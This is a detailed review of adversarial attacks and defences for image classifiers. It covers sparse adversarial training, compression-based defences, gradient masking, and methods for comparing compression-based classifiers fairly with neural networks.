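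Training with sAT also works on larger images. On traffic signs resized to 224 × 224 pixels, an attacker who could change 600 pixels, about 1.2% of the image, cut an undefended network's accuracy from 99.9% to 0.3%. The accuracy of a network trained with sAT fell only from 99.8% to 85.4%.

The protection is still fairly specific to scattered pixels. When the attacker could change one 5 × 5 patch (25 adjacent pixels), the sTRADES network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 26.7%, compared with 55.9% for a network trained against such patches.

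### The newest figures

A stronger attack has since lowered the estimate for sTRADES. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) describes a search that uses the gradient to choose which pixels to try changing, but keeps a change only if it shrinks the margin. On 2,000 test images, Zhong and Liu's set of attacks left the 20-pixel sTRADES network with 61.3% accuracy, and the new search reduced this to 58.0%. A longer run of an almost identical search reduced it to 55.3%.

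Testing these networks with gradient attacks alone makes them look far more robust than they are. Zhong and Liu's two gradient attacks left sTRADES over 80% accurate, but the random search reduced its accuracy to 61.8%. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* found that on both sparse-trained networks, the pixels that the gradient ranked as most useful to change tended to be among the least useful.

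The same paper tests a sparse-trained network with budgets as small as five pixels. The table gives the lower of two results, one from the older set of attacks and one from the new search.

| Training | Accuracy with five pixels changed |
|---|---|
| Undefended | 5.7% |
| L∞ | 44.3% |
| L2 | 59.6% |
| sAT | 71.2% |

Ordinary adversarial training therefore helps more against attacks on very few pixels than the 20-pixel results suggest. Neither paper reports one-pixel figures for sparse-trained networks, which would be the natural comparison with the 2021 experiment.

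All these numbers are upper estimates. Proving that no permitted change can fool a classifier requires a verification method, such as *FocusBranch* (2026), which is designed for changes to a few pixels.

### What sparse training costs

The sTRADES network's clean accuracy is 4.1 percentage points lower than the undefended network's. Training also takes longer. Each attack step requires about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so 20 attack steps increase the computation roughly 20-fold. On one graphics processor, training took five and a half hours for sTRADES on CIFAR-10 and 325 hours for sAT on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

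Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, tried to reduce this to a single attack step, which failed with sAT. One network was 77.5% accurate on unaltered images and 90.4% accurate on images altered by the one-step attack, but 0% accurate against the full set of attacks. It had learned to recognise the weak attack's changes rather than to ignore changed pixels.

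The main cause was that the one-step attack chose the wrong pixels. Making its changes larger or smaller didn't help. Training against sparse attacks is also inherently less stable than other adversarial training, because a slight adjustment to the weights can move the worst attack to entirely different pixels and make the training gradient jump. Zhong and colleagues found this instability even when the attack could change only one pixel.

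To remedy this, they smoothed the loss by replacing all-or-nothing labels with ones that give some probability to other classes, training on a mixture of clean and attacked images, and adding random noise.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with 20 pixels changed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| sTRADES, 20 steps | 89.8% | 61.7% | 5 h 30 min |
| sTRADES, 20 steps, with smoothing and noise | 82.2% | 65.5% | 5 h 22 min |
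| sTRADES, 1 step, with smoothing and noise | 82.5% | 63.0% | 50 min |

The one-step method makes sparse training practical, but the extra robustness lowers clean accuracy. The 20-step version gains 3.8 points of accuracy under attack but loses 7.6 points of clean accuracy. The 2026 search was not tried on the two smoothed networks, but it would probably lower their robust accuracy too.

### Compressing the image first

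Input compression needs no retraining, so it is attractive for networks already in use. JPEG, the usual choice, divides a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 patterns, from a uniform shade to very fine checks. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, using the coarsest rounding for the finest patterns. Faint adversarial noise is often mostly fine detail, so this rounding can remove it.

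Early results with image compression were promising. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), Dziugaite and others found in 2016 that JPEG largely reversed the loss of accuracy caused by the fast gradient sign method, but concluded that compression alone was far from an effective defence. *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017) reported that JPEG could "dramatically reduce" the effects of attacks, especially when several networks voted. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) found that both formats worked against the fast gradient sign method and its multi-step version, and that JPEG2000 worked better, especially at high compression.

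These attacks mostly didn't account for the compression. JPEG's rounding has no useful gradient, so an attacker can't simply calculate how a pixel affects the network's output after compression. In 2017, Richard Shin and Dawn Song replaced the rounding with a smooth approximation, and their altered images still fooled the network after JPEG compression. Stronger compression is a poor defense because it also destroys details that the network needs.

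A rough calculation for a grey image suggests that JPEG would blur a pixel attack rather than erase it. On the 0–255 scale, random noise of ±8 typically adds about 8 to the strength of each pattern. At JPEG's middle quality setting, the finest patterns have rounding steps of about 100, so rounding removes most of the noise there. Turning one pixel from black to white adds about 32 to the block's average-brightness pattern, which has a rounding step of only 16, so part of the change survives, spread over the block. It would take a test to show whether that is enough to fool a network. Morshed and colleagues list several studies of defences against one-pixel attacks, but the JPEG results above are for attacks that can change the whole image.

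### Codecs that invent detail

Newer codecs use neural networks to compress and restore images. Some aim to stay as close as possible to the original pixels, while others aim for realism and fill in plausible details, such as the texture of leaves, where compression has removed the real ones. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested whether realism helps against attacks.

Each codec processed the images before an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified them. Some attacks ignored the codec, some used its gradient, and others used the gradient of a second network trained to imitate the codec. The table gives accuracy with an L∞ budget of 8/255, and the attacks ran for ten steps. Hyperprior and HiFiC have similar designs, but HiFiC produces more realistic images. CRDR has an adjustable level of realism.

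| Codec | No attack | Attack that ignores the codec | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.3% | 60.8% | 0.2% |
| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 27.2% | 0.02% |
| HiFiC | 61.5% | 56.8% | 6.7% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0% | 44.1% | 8.6% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 57.4% | 21.2% |

JPEG looks like a good defence only when the attacker doesn't account for it. Testing a defence with a single attack can also be misleading. An attack using Hyperprior's own gradient left accuracy at 78.7%, as if there had been no attack, but using the imitation network's gradient reduced it to almost zero.

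Realism seems to help. Räber and colleagues argue that it keeps restored pictures looking like the ones the network trained on, while the invented details hide the adversarial noise. But the protection is modest and depends on the attack being short. On a sample of 5,000 images, increasing the attack from 10 steps to 400 reduced accuracy from 24.4% to 6.5% with high-realism CRDR, and from 8.6% to 1.5% with the low-realism version.

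Putting high-realism CRDR in front of 11 networks that already had strong defences lowered the accuracy of every one, so there is little reason to add a codec to an adversarially trained network. All the tests used L∞ budgets, so they don't show what a realistic codec would do with a few altered pixels. It might remove them as noise or build new details around them.

### Attacks after compression

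Input compression assumes that the attacker alters the image before the codec processes it. In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) reversed the order by compressing each image with JPEG, then letting the attacker alter it before it reached an undefended network. This could happen if someone tampers with uploaded pictures after a website compresses them.

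On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the fast gradient sign method left a ResNet-18 with 23.4% accuracy on ordinary images and 8.5% on compressed ones. Evans and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy on compressed images to smaller margins, because compression discards information that separated the right class from the others. This is compatible with the early JPEG studies, since compression can remove an existing adversarial change and still leave the image more vulnerable to a later one.

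The size of the effect is less certain because the networks had no extra training on compressed images, so compression alone may account for some of the lost accuracy. The order made no difference against a stronger multi-step attack on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 0% either way. These comparisons, too, used attacks that change the whole image.

### A fair opponent

For black-and-white automaton images like those from 2021, a fair comparison for the compression-based classifier would be a small convolutional network like Fernandes's, with pooling that averages the evidence and training against pixel flips. The 275 training images allow only 281,600 single flips, so a program could try every one after each pass through the data and train on the most damaging. To train against several flips at once, it could use a sparse attack with a larger pixel budget in training than in testing, as sTRADES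 does. Both classifiers should get the same training images.

For handwritten digits, compression-based classifiers should be compared with a network that thresholds its input and is trained against sparse attacks. A network trained against L∞ attacks would be a poor choice. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) found that thresholding alone gave an ordinary MNIST network about as much L∞ robustness as a well-known adversarially trained one. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) lists a 2018 sparse defence by Bafna and others, along with Binary ABS, among the MNIST models most robust to L0 changes. Bafna's defence would be a useful second comparison. Binary ABS chooses labels by something close to description length, so a win for it wouldn't settle whether compression-based classifiers or neural networks are better.

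For digits, the number of pixel changes a network is trained to ignore should also be limited. The 2020 paper found that more robust models tend to agree with people less often when an alteration turns one digit into another. A network trained to ignore 40 changed pixels may still classify a picture as a 3 after those changes make it look like an 8 to people.

For small colour photographs, the sTRADES network is the obvious one to compare with compression-based classifiers. It still labels about 55% of CIFAR-10 images correctly after the strongest published attack on 20 pixels. The best compressor that Jiang and colleagues tested labelled only about 40% correctly with no attack, though it learned from far fewer labelled examples. Unless more examples raise that figure considerably, the compressor would be less accurate than sTRADES under a 20-pixel attack, even if the attack never changed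 its answers.

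## How can such different classifiers be tested fairly?

The attacks that work best on neural networks follow gradients, and a compressor has no useful gradient. Running only those attacks on both would make the compressor look robust even if it wasn't. A fair test checks every possible change when there are few enough, runs the same gradient-free searches on every classifier, and then attacks each classifier with the method that works best against it. Testing the 2021 claim this way takes fairly little computation because the images are small and black and white.

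### Gradient masking

A compressed file is a whole number of bytes long, so when a pixel changes slightly, the file's size either stays the same or jumps. The slope of file size with respect to pixel values is therefore zero almost everywhere, so a gradient attack has no direction to follow.

Researchers call this gradient masking, and it has repeatedly misled them about neural networks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks defeated six of those completely and the seventh partly.

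One of the seven was thermometer encoding, which replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and so does any value close to it, so a slight change has no effect. The designers also trained their network on attacked images, and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attack could shift each colour value by up to 0.031.

The 2018 attack used the real encoding to get the network's output, but replaced it with a smooth ramp when calculating the gradient. This reduced accuracy to 30%. The same kind of training without the encoding gave 47%, so the defence had made the network easier to fool. The designers' own results had already suggested that their direct attack was weak, because it left accuracy at 80% while images made to fool a different network cut it to 67%. A good direct attack should reduce accuracy at least as much as images made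 for another network.

Two years later, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* broke thirteen more defences, although the designers of nearly all of them had tried adaptive attacks. One defence, by Bafna and others, keeps only the strongest wave patterns in an image, much as JPEG does. Bafna and others reported over 75% accuracy on MNIST with 55 changed pixels, but they had tested it on images made to fool an undefended network. The 2020 paper attacked the whole system and needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with about 15 for a network with no defence.

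Bafna's defence had a usable gradient, but its designers didn't use it when they attacked the defence. The defence is therefore a poor baseline for judging a compression-based classifier, even though it appears in a 2020 list of the MNIST models most robust to pixel changes.

### Attack practice in 2025 and 2026

The usual test of a network's resistance to pixel attacks is now sparse-AutoAttack, a set of three attacks that Zhong and Liu assembled. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* found that each of the three was the best on some networks but much weaker than the full set on others.

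In *On Attacks (Dis)Similarities to Test Adversarial Defense*, Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli looked for a way to tell in advance which attacks are redundant. They ran 12 attacks on two networks in many configurations, producing 22,200 altered images for each, and tried to group the attacks by how they changed the images. Most didn't form consistent groups, and the researchers concluded that dropping any attack could make a test less valid.

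Writing a new attack for each classifier takes expert time, and according to the 2020 paper this work "cannot be automated". Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could do it in *AutoAdvExBench*. Their best agent broke 75% of defences written as homework-style exercises but only 13% of those from real research code. A stronger model broke 21% of the real ones. Those figures are from March 2025 and probably understate what an agent can do now, because models have improved a lot since then. In *APEX* (2026), which concerns AI agents rather than images, a language model writes a separate attack for each defence.

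Automated attack-writing would be especially useful for testing compression-based classifiers. Researchers have spent more than a decade looking for ways to fool neural networks, and almost no time looking for ways to fool compression-based image classifiers. A failed attack on a compression-based classifier is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than a failed attack on a network. Giving the same AI agent the same amount of time to attack each classifier would reduce this imbalance but not remove it.

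### The same images and the same budget

Every classifier should get the same training images, test images and pixel format. If a compressor accepts only black-and-white pictures, the network should get them too, because thresholding alone can greatly change the results. If the network trains on images with flipped pixels, the program that searches for a compressor's class centres should also have access to them. Researchers should choose settings such as the block size on separate validation images.

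The budget also needs an exact unit, because some attacks count changed pixels and others count changed colour values, of which each pixel has three. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) ran the same attack both ways on a network trained against L2 changes. The network misclassified 85.7% of CIFAR-10 images when the attack could change up to 24 pixels, and 63.4% when it could change up to 24 colour values.

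### Trying every change

A complete search is the fairest test available, because its result doesn't depend on anyone's skill at designing attacks. How far it can go depends on the type of image:

| Image and change | Number of possible changes |
|---|---|
| 32 × 32 black and white, one flip | 1,024 |
| 28 × 28 grey digit, one pixel | 199,920 |
| 32 × 32 black and white, two flips | 523,776 |
| 32 × 32 black and white, three flips | about 178 million |
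| 32 × 32 colour, one pixel | about 17 billion |

Checking every pair of pixels in the 1,375 test images from the 2021 experiment takes about 720 million classifications. This is manageable for a small network. It is also manageable for a classifier using BDM, because flipping two pixels changes at most two blocks, so the program can update its totals instead of recalculating them from scratch.

Gzip with nearest neighbours is much slower. If it compares each picture with 275 training images, testing every pair requires about 198 billion compressions, which would take 23 days at an assumed 100,000 compressions a second. Testing a random sample of 100 test images would take less than two days and still give an exact answer for each image in the sample.

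### Searching without gradients

For larger budgets, the test needs a search that works on any classifier. Kotyan and Vargas recommend black-box attacks for comparing networks with completely different methods, since these attacks don't depend on how a classifier learns. Sparse-RS, the gradient-free member of Zhong and Liu's set, is a good choice. Adapted to black-and-white images, with a budget of *k* flips, it works like this:

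1. The program flips *k* randomly chosen pixels and records the margin.
2. It restores some of those pixels and flips the same number of new ones.
3. If the margin has shrunk, it keeps the swap. Otherwise it undoes it.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, swapping fewer pixels as the search goes on, until the label changes or it runs out of queries.

On colour images, each chosen pixel gets a random colour with red, green and blue each at its minimum or maximum.

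Random swapping is efficient when the attack keeps only the swaps that improve it. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* gives an example with 1,024 pixels, 50 of which help the attacker. The attacker may change 20 pixels, and the label changes once ten of them are helpful. If every helpful pixel shrinks the margin by the same amount, this attack succeeds after about 300 steps on average. An attack that accepts every step and has no useful gradient would succeed at most about once in 70 million steps.

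Sparse-RS can also beat gradient attacks on ordinary networks. With 50 changed pixels, it left a ResNet-50 wrong on 95.8% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 81.2% for the better of two gradient attacks under the same pixel limit.

Its most relevant result here concerns ABS, the digit classifier that labels images by something close to description length. Computing gradients through ABS is very expensive because it runs a search for every image, so Schott and colleagues had relied on weaker black-box attacks. Croce and colleagues ran Sparse-RS on 100 test digits, with 12 changed pixels allowed:

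| Classifier | Accuracy under the Pointwise Attack | Accuracy under Sparse-RS |
|---|---|---|
| ABS | 69% | 45% |
| Binary ABS | 77% | 49% |

The first column comes from the 2019 version of the ABS paper, whose figures are somewhat lower than those from 2018. A better search therefore considerably weakened the best evidence for a description-length classifier. Croce and colleagues didn't run Sparse-RS on the other classifiers in the original comparison, so it is unclear how much of ABS's lead remains.

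Sparse-RS suits a comparison between networks and compressors because it depends only on whether the margin shrank, not by how much, so it doesn't matter that one margin is in bits and the other in probability. However, gzip's whole-byte sizes cause many ties, and the published version of Sparse-RS rejects a swap that leaves the margin unchanged, so it could easily get stuck. Accepting ties would let it keep moving, and so would measuring the compressed length in bits before gzip rounds it up.

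### Using only the label

Decision-based attacks don't use scores. One such attack, the Pointwise Attack, restores original pixels one at a time as long as the label stays wrong.

More recent versions are much stronger. *RLGPA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) restores pixels in groups. Large groups save queries at the start, when most of the changes are unnecessary, but later they tend to undo a change the attack needs, which brings back the correct label. A small neural network learns during the attack which group size and order to try next. In a test on CIFAR-10, the researchers chose a wrong label for each image and let the attack change 1% of the colour values. RLGPA succeeded on 61% of images and an older method called SparseEvo on 25%. The Pointwise Attack succeeded on none, so a test that used it alone would have made the classifier look perfectly robust.

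Label-only attacks are a useful check on compressors with awkward scores. But a list of scores contains more information than a label, so Zhou and colleagues don't compare query counts between label-only attacks and attacks that use scores. It makes sense to separate them here too, with a column in the results for each type of attack.

### Equal queries, not equal time

*AttackBench* (2024) points out that new attacks often look better than old ones because researchers didn't allow both the same number of queries to the network. It therefore sets the same maximum for every attack. A comparison of classifiers needs the same rule, and the limit should be on queries rather than time.

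Suppose a network labels 100,000 images a second and a compression-based classifier labels 100. In a one-minute attack on a single image, an attacker could try six million guesses against the network but only 6,000 against the compressor. The compressor might survive only because it is slow. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* likewise argues that a defence hasn't increased robustness if it only makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one.

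Queries are harder to count for gradient attacks, because each step runs the network forwards and then backwards to get the gradient. *σ-zero* counts the two passes equally, so it gives Sparse-RS 2,000 queries for every 1,000 gradient steps. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* counts the backward pass as two forward passes, which would give Sparse-RS 3,000 queries. Either method is reasonable if the researchers say which they used. Adaptive attacks should run without a strict limit until more queries stop helping.

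### Each classifier's strongest attack

For networks, the strongest attacks use gradients. The number of changed pixels is a whole number, so it has no useful gradient either. *σ-zero* replaces it with a smooth approximation:

*count ≈ Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + 0.001)*

where *δᵢ* is the change to one colour value. A change of 0.5 counts as 0.996, a change of 0.01 counts as 0.09, and no change counts as 0. The attack can now use gradients to reduce both the margin and the count. After each step, it erases every change smaller than a threshold. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises while the label is wrong and falls while it is right, so the attack removes more changes whenever it is succeeding.

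*σ-zero* looks for the smallest successful change, which is a slightly different task from making the best use of a fixed budget. On standard CIFAR-10 networks, *σ-zero* and an older attack, PGD₀, failed on 1.8 to 5.8 times as many images as Zhong and Liu's set of attacks. A good test of a network would therefore include that set and the newer search from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, with *σ-zero* as an addition. On black-and-white images, the program must also round every change to a full flip or no flip and then check the label again.

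The newer search owes much of its strength to rejecting changes that don't shrink the real margin. When its designers made it accept everything the gradient suggested, it left 9.1 to 29.2 percentage points more images unfooled. The same recipe should work on a compressor, with knowledge of the compressor in place of the gradient:

- Against BDM, the program would target the blocks that set the correct centre apart from a rival's. The score is a sum over blocks, so it could find the most damaging flips within each block and then combine the best ones.
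- Against gzip, it would read the list of matches the compressor found and use it to choose which copies to break or extend.

Nobody seems to have built either attack. Without them, high robust accuracy for a compression-based classifier would be much weaker evidence of robustness than the same figure for a neural network.

### Transferred images

An extra test that needs little compute is to run the compression-based classifier on the images that fooled the neural network, and vice versa. If transferred images fool a classifier more often than the direct attack does, the direct attack is broken, as it was with thermometer encoding.

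When adversarial images made for one classifier fail to fool another, that is very little evidence that the second is robust. Two networks with the same design can differ greatly inside if they start from different random weights, and a network and a compressor have even less in common. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* estimates that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. Transferred images therefore couldn't establish that Brain Programming is immune.

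### Proving that a label is safe

Attacks can only prove that a classifier is fragile, not that it is robust. Randomized ablation can guarantee robustness, and it works with any classifier that can handle missing pixels. In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) hide all but *k* randomly chosen pixels and have the classifier label what is left. They repeat this thousands of times and take the most common label.

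If an attacker changes a few pixels, most of the random samples won't include any of them, so those votes can't change. For an image with *d* pixels, *r* of them altered, the chance that a sample includes at least one altered pixel is

*Δ = 1 − C(d − r, k) / C(d, k)*

where *C(d, k)* is the number of ways to choose *k* pixels from *d*. No label's share of the votes can rise or fall by more than Δ. If the winner's share stays above one half even after subtracting Δ, no attack on *r* pixels can change the result.

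For example, each random sample might keep 64 of the 1,024 pixels in a 32 × 32 image. If the classifier labels 8,500 of 10,000 samples as rule 110, the true share is at least 84.4% with 95% confidence.

| Altered pixels | Δ | Share that rule 110 is sure to keep |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3% | 78.2% |
| 5 | 27.6% | 56.8% |
| 6 | 32.2% | 52.2% |
| 7 | 36.4% | 48.0% |

Therefore, no six flips can change the label, even if the attacker knows everything about the classifier. The guarantee does not cover seven flips, although an attack with seven might still fail.

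On MNIST, Levine and Feizi kept 45 of 784 pixels and used a small convolutional network. They could guarantee the correct label against eight changed pixels for at least half of the test images, with 96.7% clean accuracy. The Pointwise Attack needed a median of 31 pixels, so the true median is between 8 and 31, and probably well below 31 because that attack can be weak. The guarantee lowers clean accuracy more on photographs. On CIFAR-10, guaranteeing the label against seven changed pixels for half of the images reduced clean accuracy from 93.0% to 78.3%.

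The guarantee applies only to the voting system built around a classifier, so certifying a system built around gzip wouldn't show that the ordinary gzip classifier is robust. The certified system would also be slow, because with 1,000 stored examples and 10,000 samples, labelling one image would take ten million joint compressions.

Ablation suits BDM badly because 64 randomly chosen pixels would almost never include a complete 4 × 4 block. Hiding whole blocks would work better. With eight of an image's 64 blocks visible, three flips can affect at most three blocks, so Δ is 33.5% and the winning rule would need more than 83.5% of the votes. It is not known whether eight blocks are enough to recognise a rule.

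### What to report

The main result should be a table of robust accuracy at several pixel budgets, starting with zero flips, which gives clean accuracy. Kotyan and Vargas use 1, 3, 5 and 10 pixels, and adding 2 would use the complete search over pairs. An image should count as safe only if every attack on it failed. Averaging the success rates of separate attacks would hide that different attacks may fool different images. The vulnerable-pixel rate is worth reporting for comparison with the 2021 results, but it can't replace robust accuracy.

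Small test sets leave a lot of uncertainty. The 45% for ABS comes from 100 images, so its margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. With 1,375 images and a robust accuracy of 90%, the margin is about 1.6 points. Because both classifiers are tested on the same images, McNemar's test can compare them more precisely, using only the images where attacks fool one classifier but not the other. Suppose attacks fool only the network on 60 images and only the compressor on 30. If the two were equally robust, each of those 90 images would be equally likely to fall in either group, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 0.2% of the time.

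This accounts for the choice of test images but not for randomness in training, so researchers should also train each classifier several times and report how much the results vary.

Evaluators should then check that the attacks work. A search that may change every pixel could turn any picture into one from another class, so robust accuracy should fall to 0%. If it stops at 20%, the search is missing adversarial images that exist. Accuracy should also keep falling as the budget grows. A label-only attack that starts from a picture of another class passes the first check automatically, so that check is useful only for searches that start from the original image.

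### Simple baselines

If the algorithmic-probability classifier beat a network, there would still be several possible reasons. Each of these baselines would help to rule one out:

| Baseline | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
| Program that counts broken rules | How much robustness does the task allow? |
| BDM classifier in which every block costs the same | Do the CTM values matter at all? |
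| BDM classifier with CTM values shuffled among the blocks | Do they matter because they measure complexity? |
| Gzip with NCD | Does another compressor do as well? |
| Small network that averages its evidence | Was the 2021 network unusually fragile? |
| The same network, trained on flipped pixels | Can a network catch up when trained for the task? |
| Nearest neighbour by differing pixels | Is matching to the nearest example enough? |

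The shuffled version is probably the most informative. It has the same set of complexity scores as the real classifier, but a simple block may now have a high score and a complicated one a low score. For a fair comparison, the program should search for new centres after shuffling, since the old ones were chosen to suit the original scores.

A nearest-neighbour classifier that counts differing pixels will probably do badly on automaton images, because two images generated by the same rule can start from completely different rows. It belongs in the comparison on handwritten digits, where it is accurate and seemed robust to random changes until it was attacked deliberately.

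### An experiment that would test the 2021 claim

The experiment would start with new images from the same eleven rules, with 25 training and 125 test images per rule, as in the original experiment. Researchers would leave out test images that two rules could have produced, such as those from rules 236 and 237 with no three adjacent white cells in the starting row. They would train the algorithmic-probability classifier and the baselines ten times each, with new training images each time.

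The first stage would test every one-pixel flip on every test image. This alone would replace the 2021 average with an exact robust accuracy. The second stage would test every pair of flips on ten images per rule, about 58 million altered images. For three, five and ten flips, each classifier would be tested with Sparse-RS (10,000 queries and five restarts), a label-only attack, and an adaptive attack designed for that classifier.

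Some pixel flips make a picture fit another rule better than its original one. The program that counts rule violations can detect these cases, and an attack should count as successful only if the original rule still has the fewest violations.

The last stage would repeat the comparison on thresholded MNIST digits with 100 labelled examples per digit. With a training set of that size, the better compression-based methods are about as accurate as simple conventional ones, so a difference in robust accuracy wouldn't merely reflect a difference in clean accuracy. The algorithmic-probability classifier may recognise digits too poorly for its robustness to matter.

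Researchers should decide in advance how large a lead would count, say five percentage points. The claim would be strongly supported if the algorithmic-probability classifier beat the flip-trained network by that much at both one and five flips, and also beat the versions with equal and shuffled block complexity values. A similar lead on digits would suggest that the advantage isn't limited to pictures that follow a short rule.

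Beating only the undefended network would do little more than confirm the original comparison. If the shuffled version did just as well, the robustness would be real, but algorithmic complexity wouldn't explain it. The clearest evidence against the claim would be finding that a classifier again had few vulnerable pixels in total but at least one in most images.
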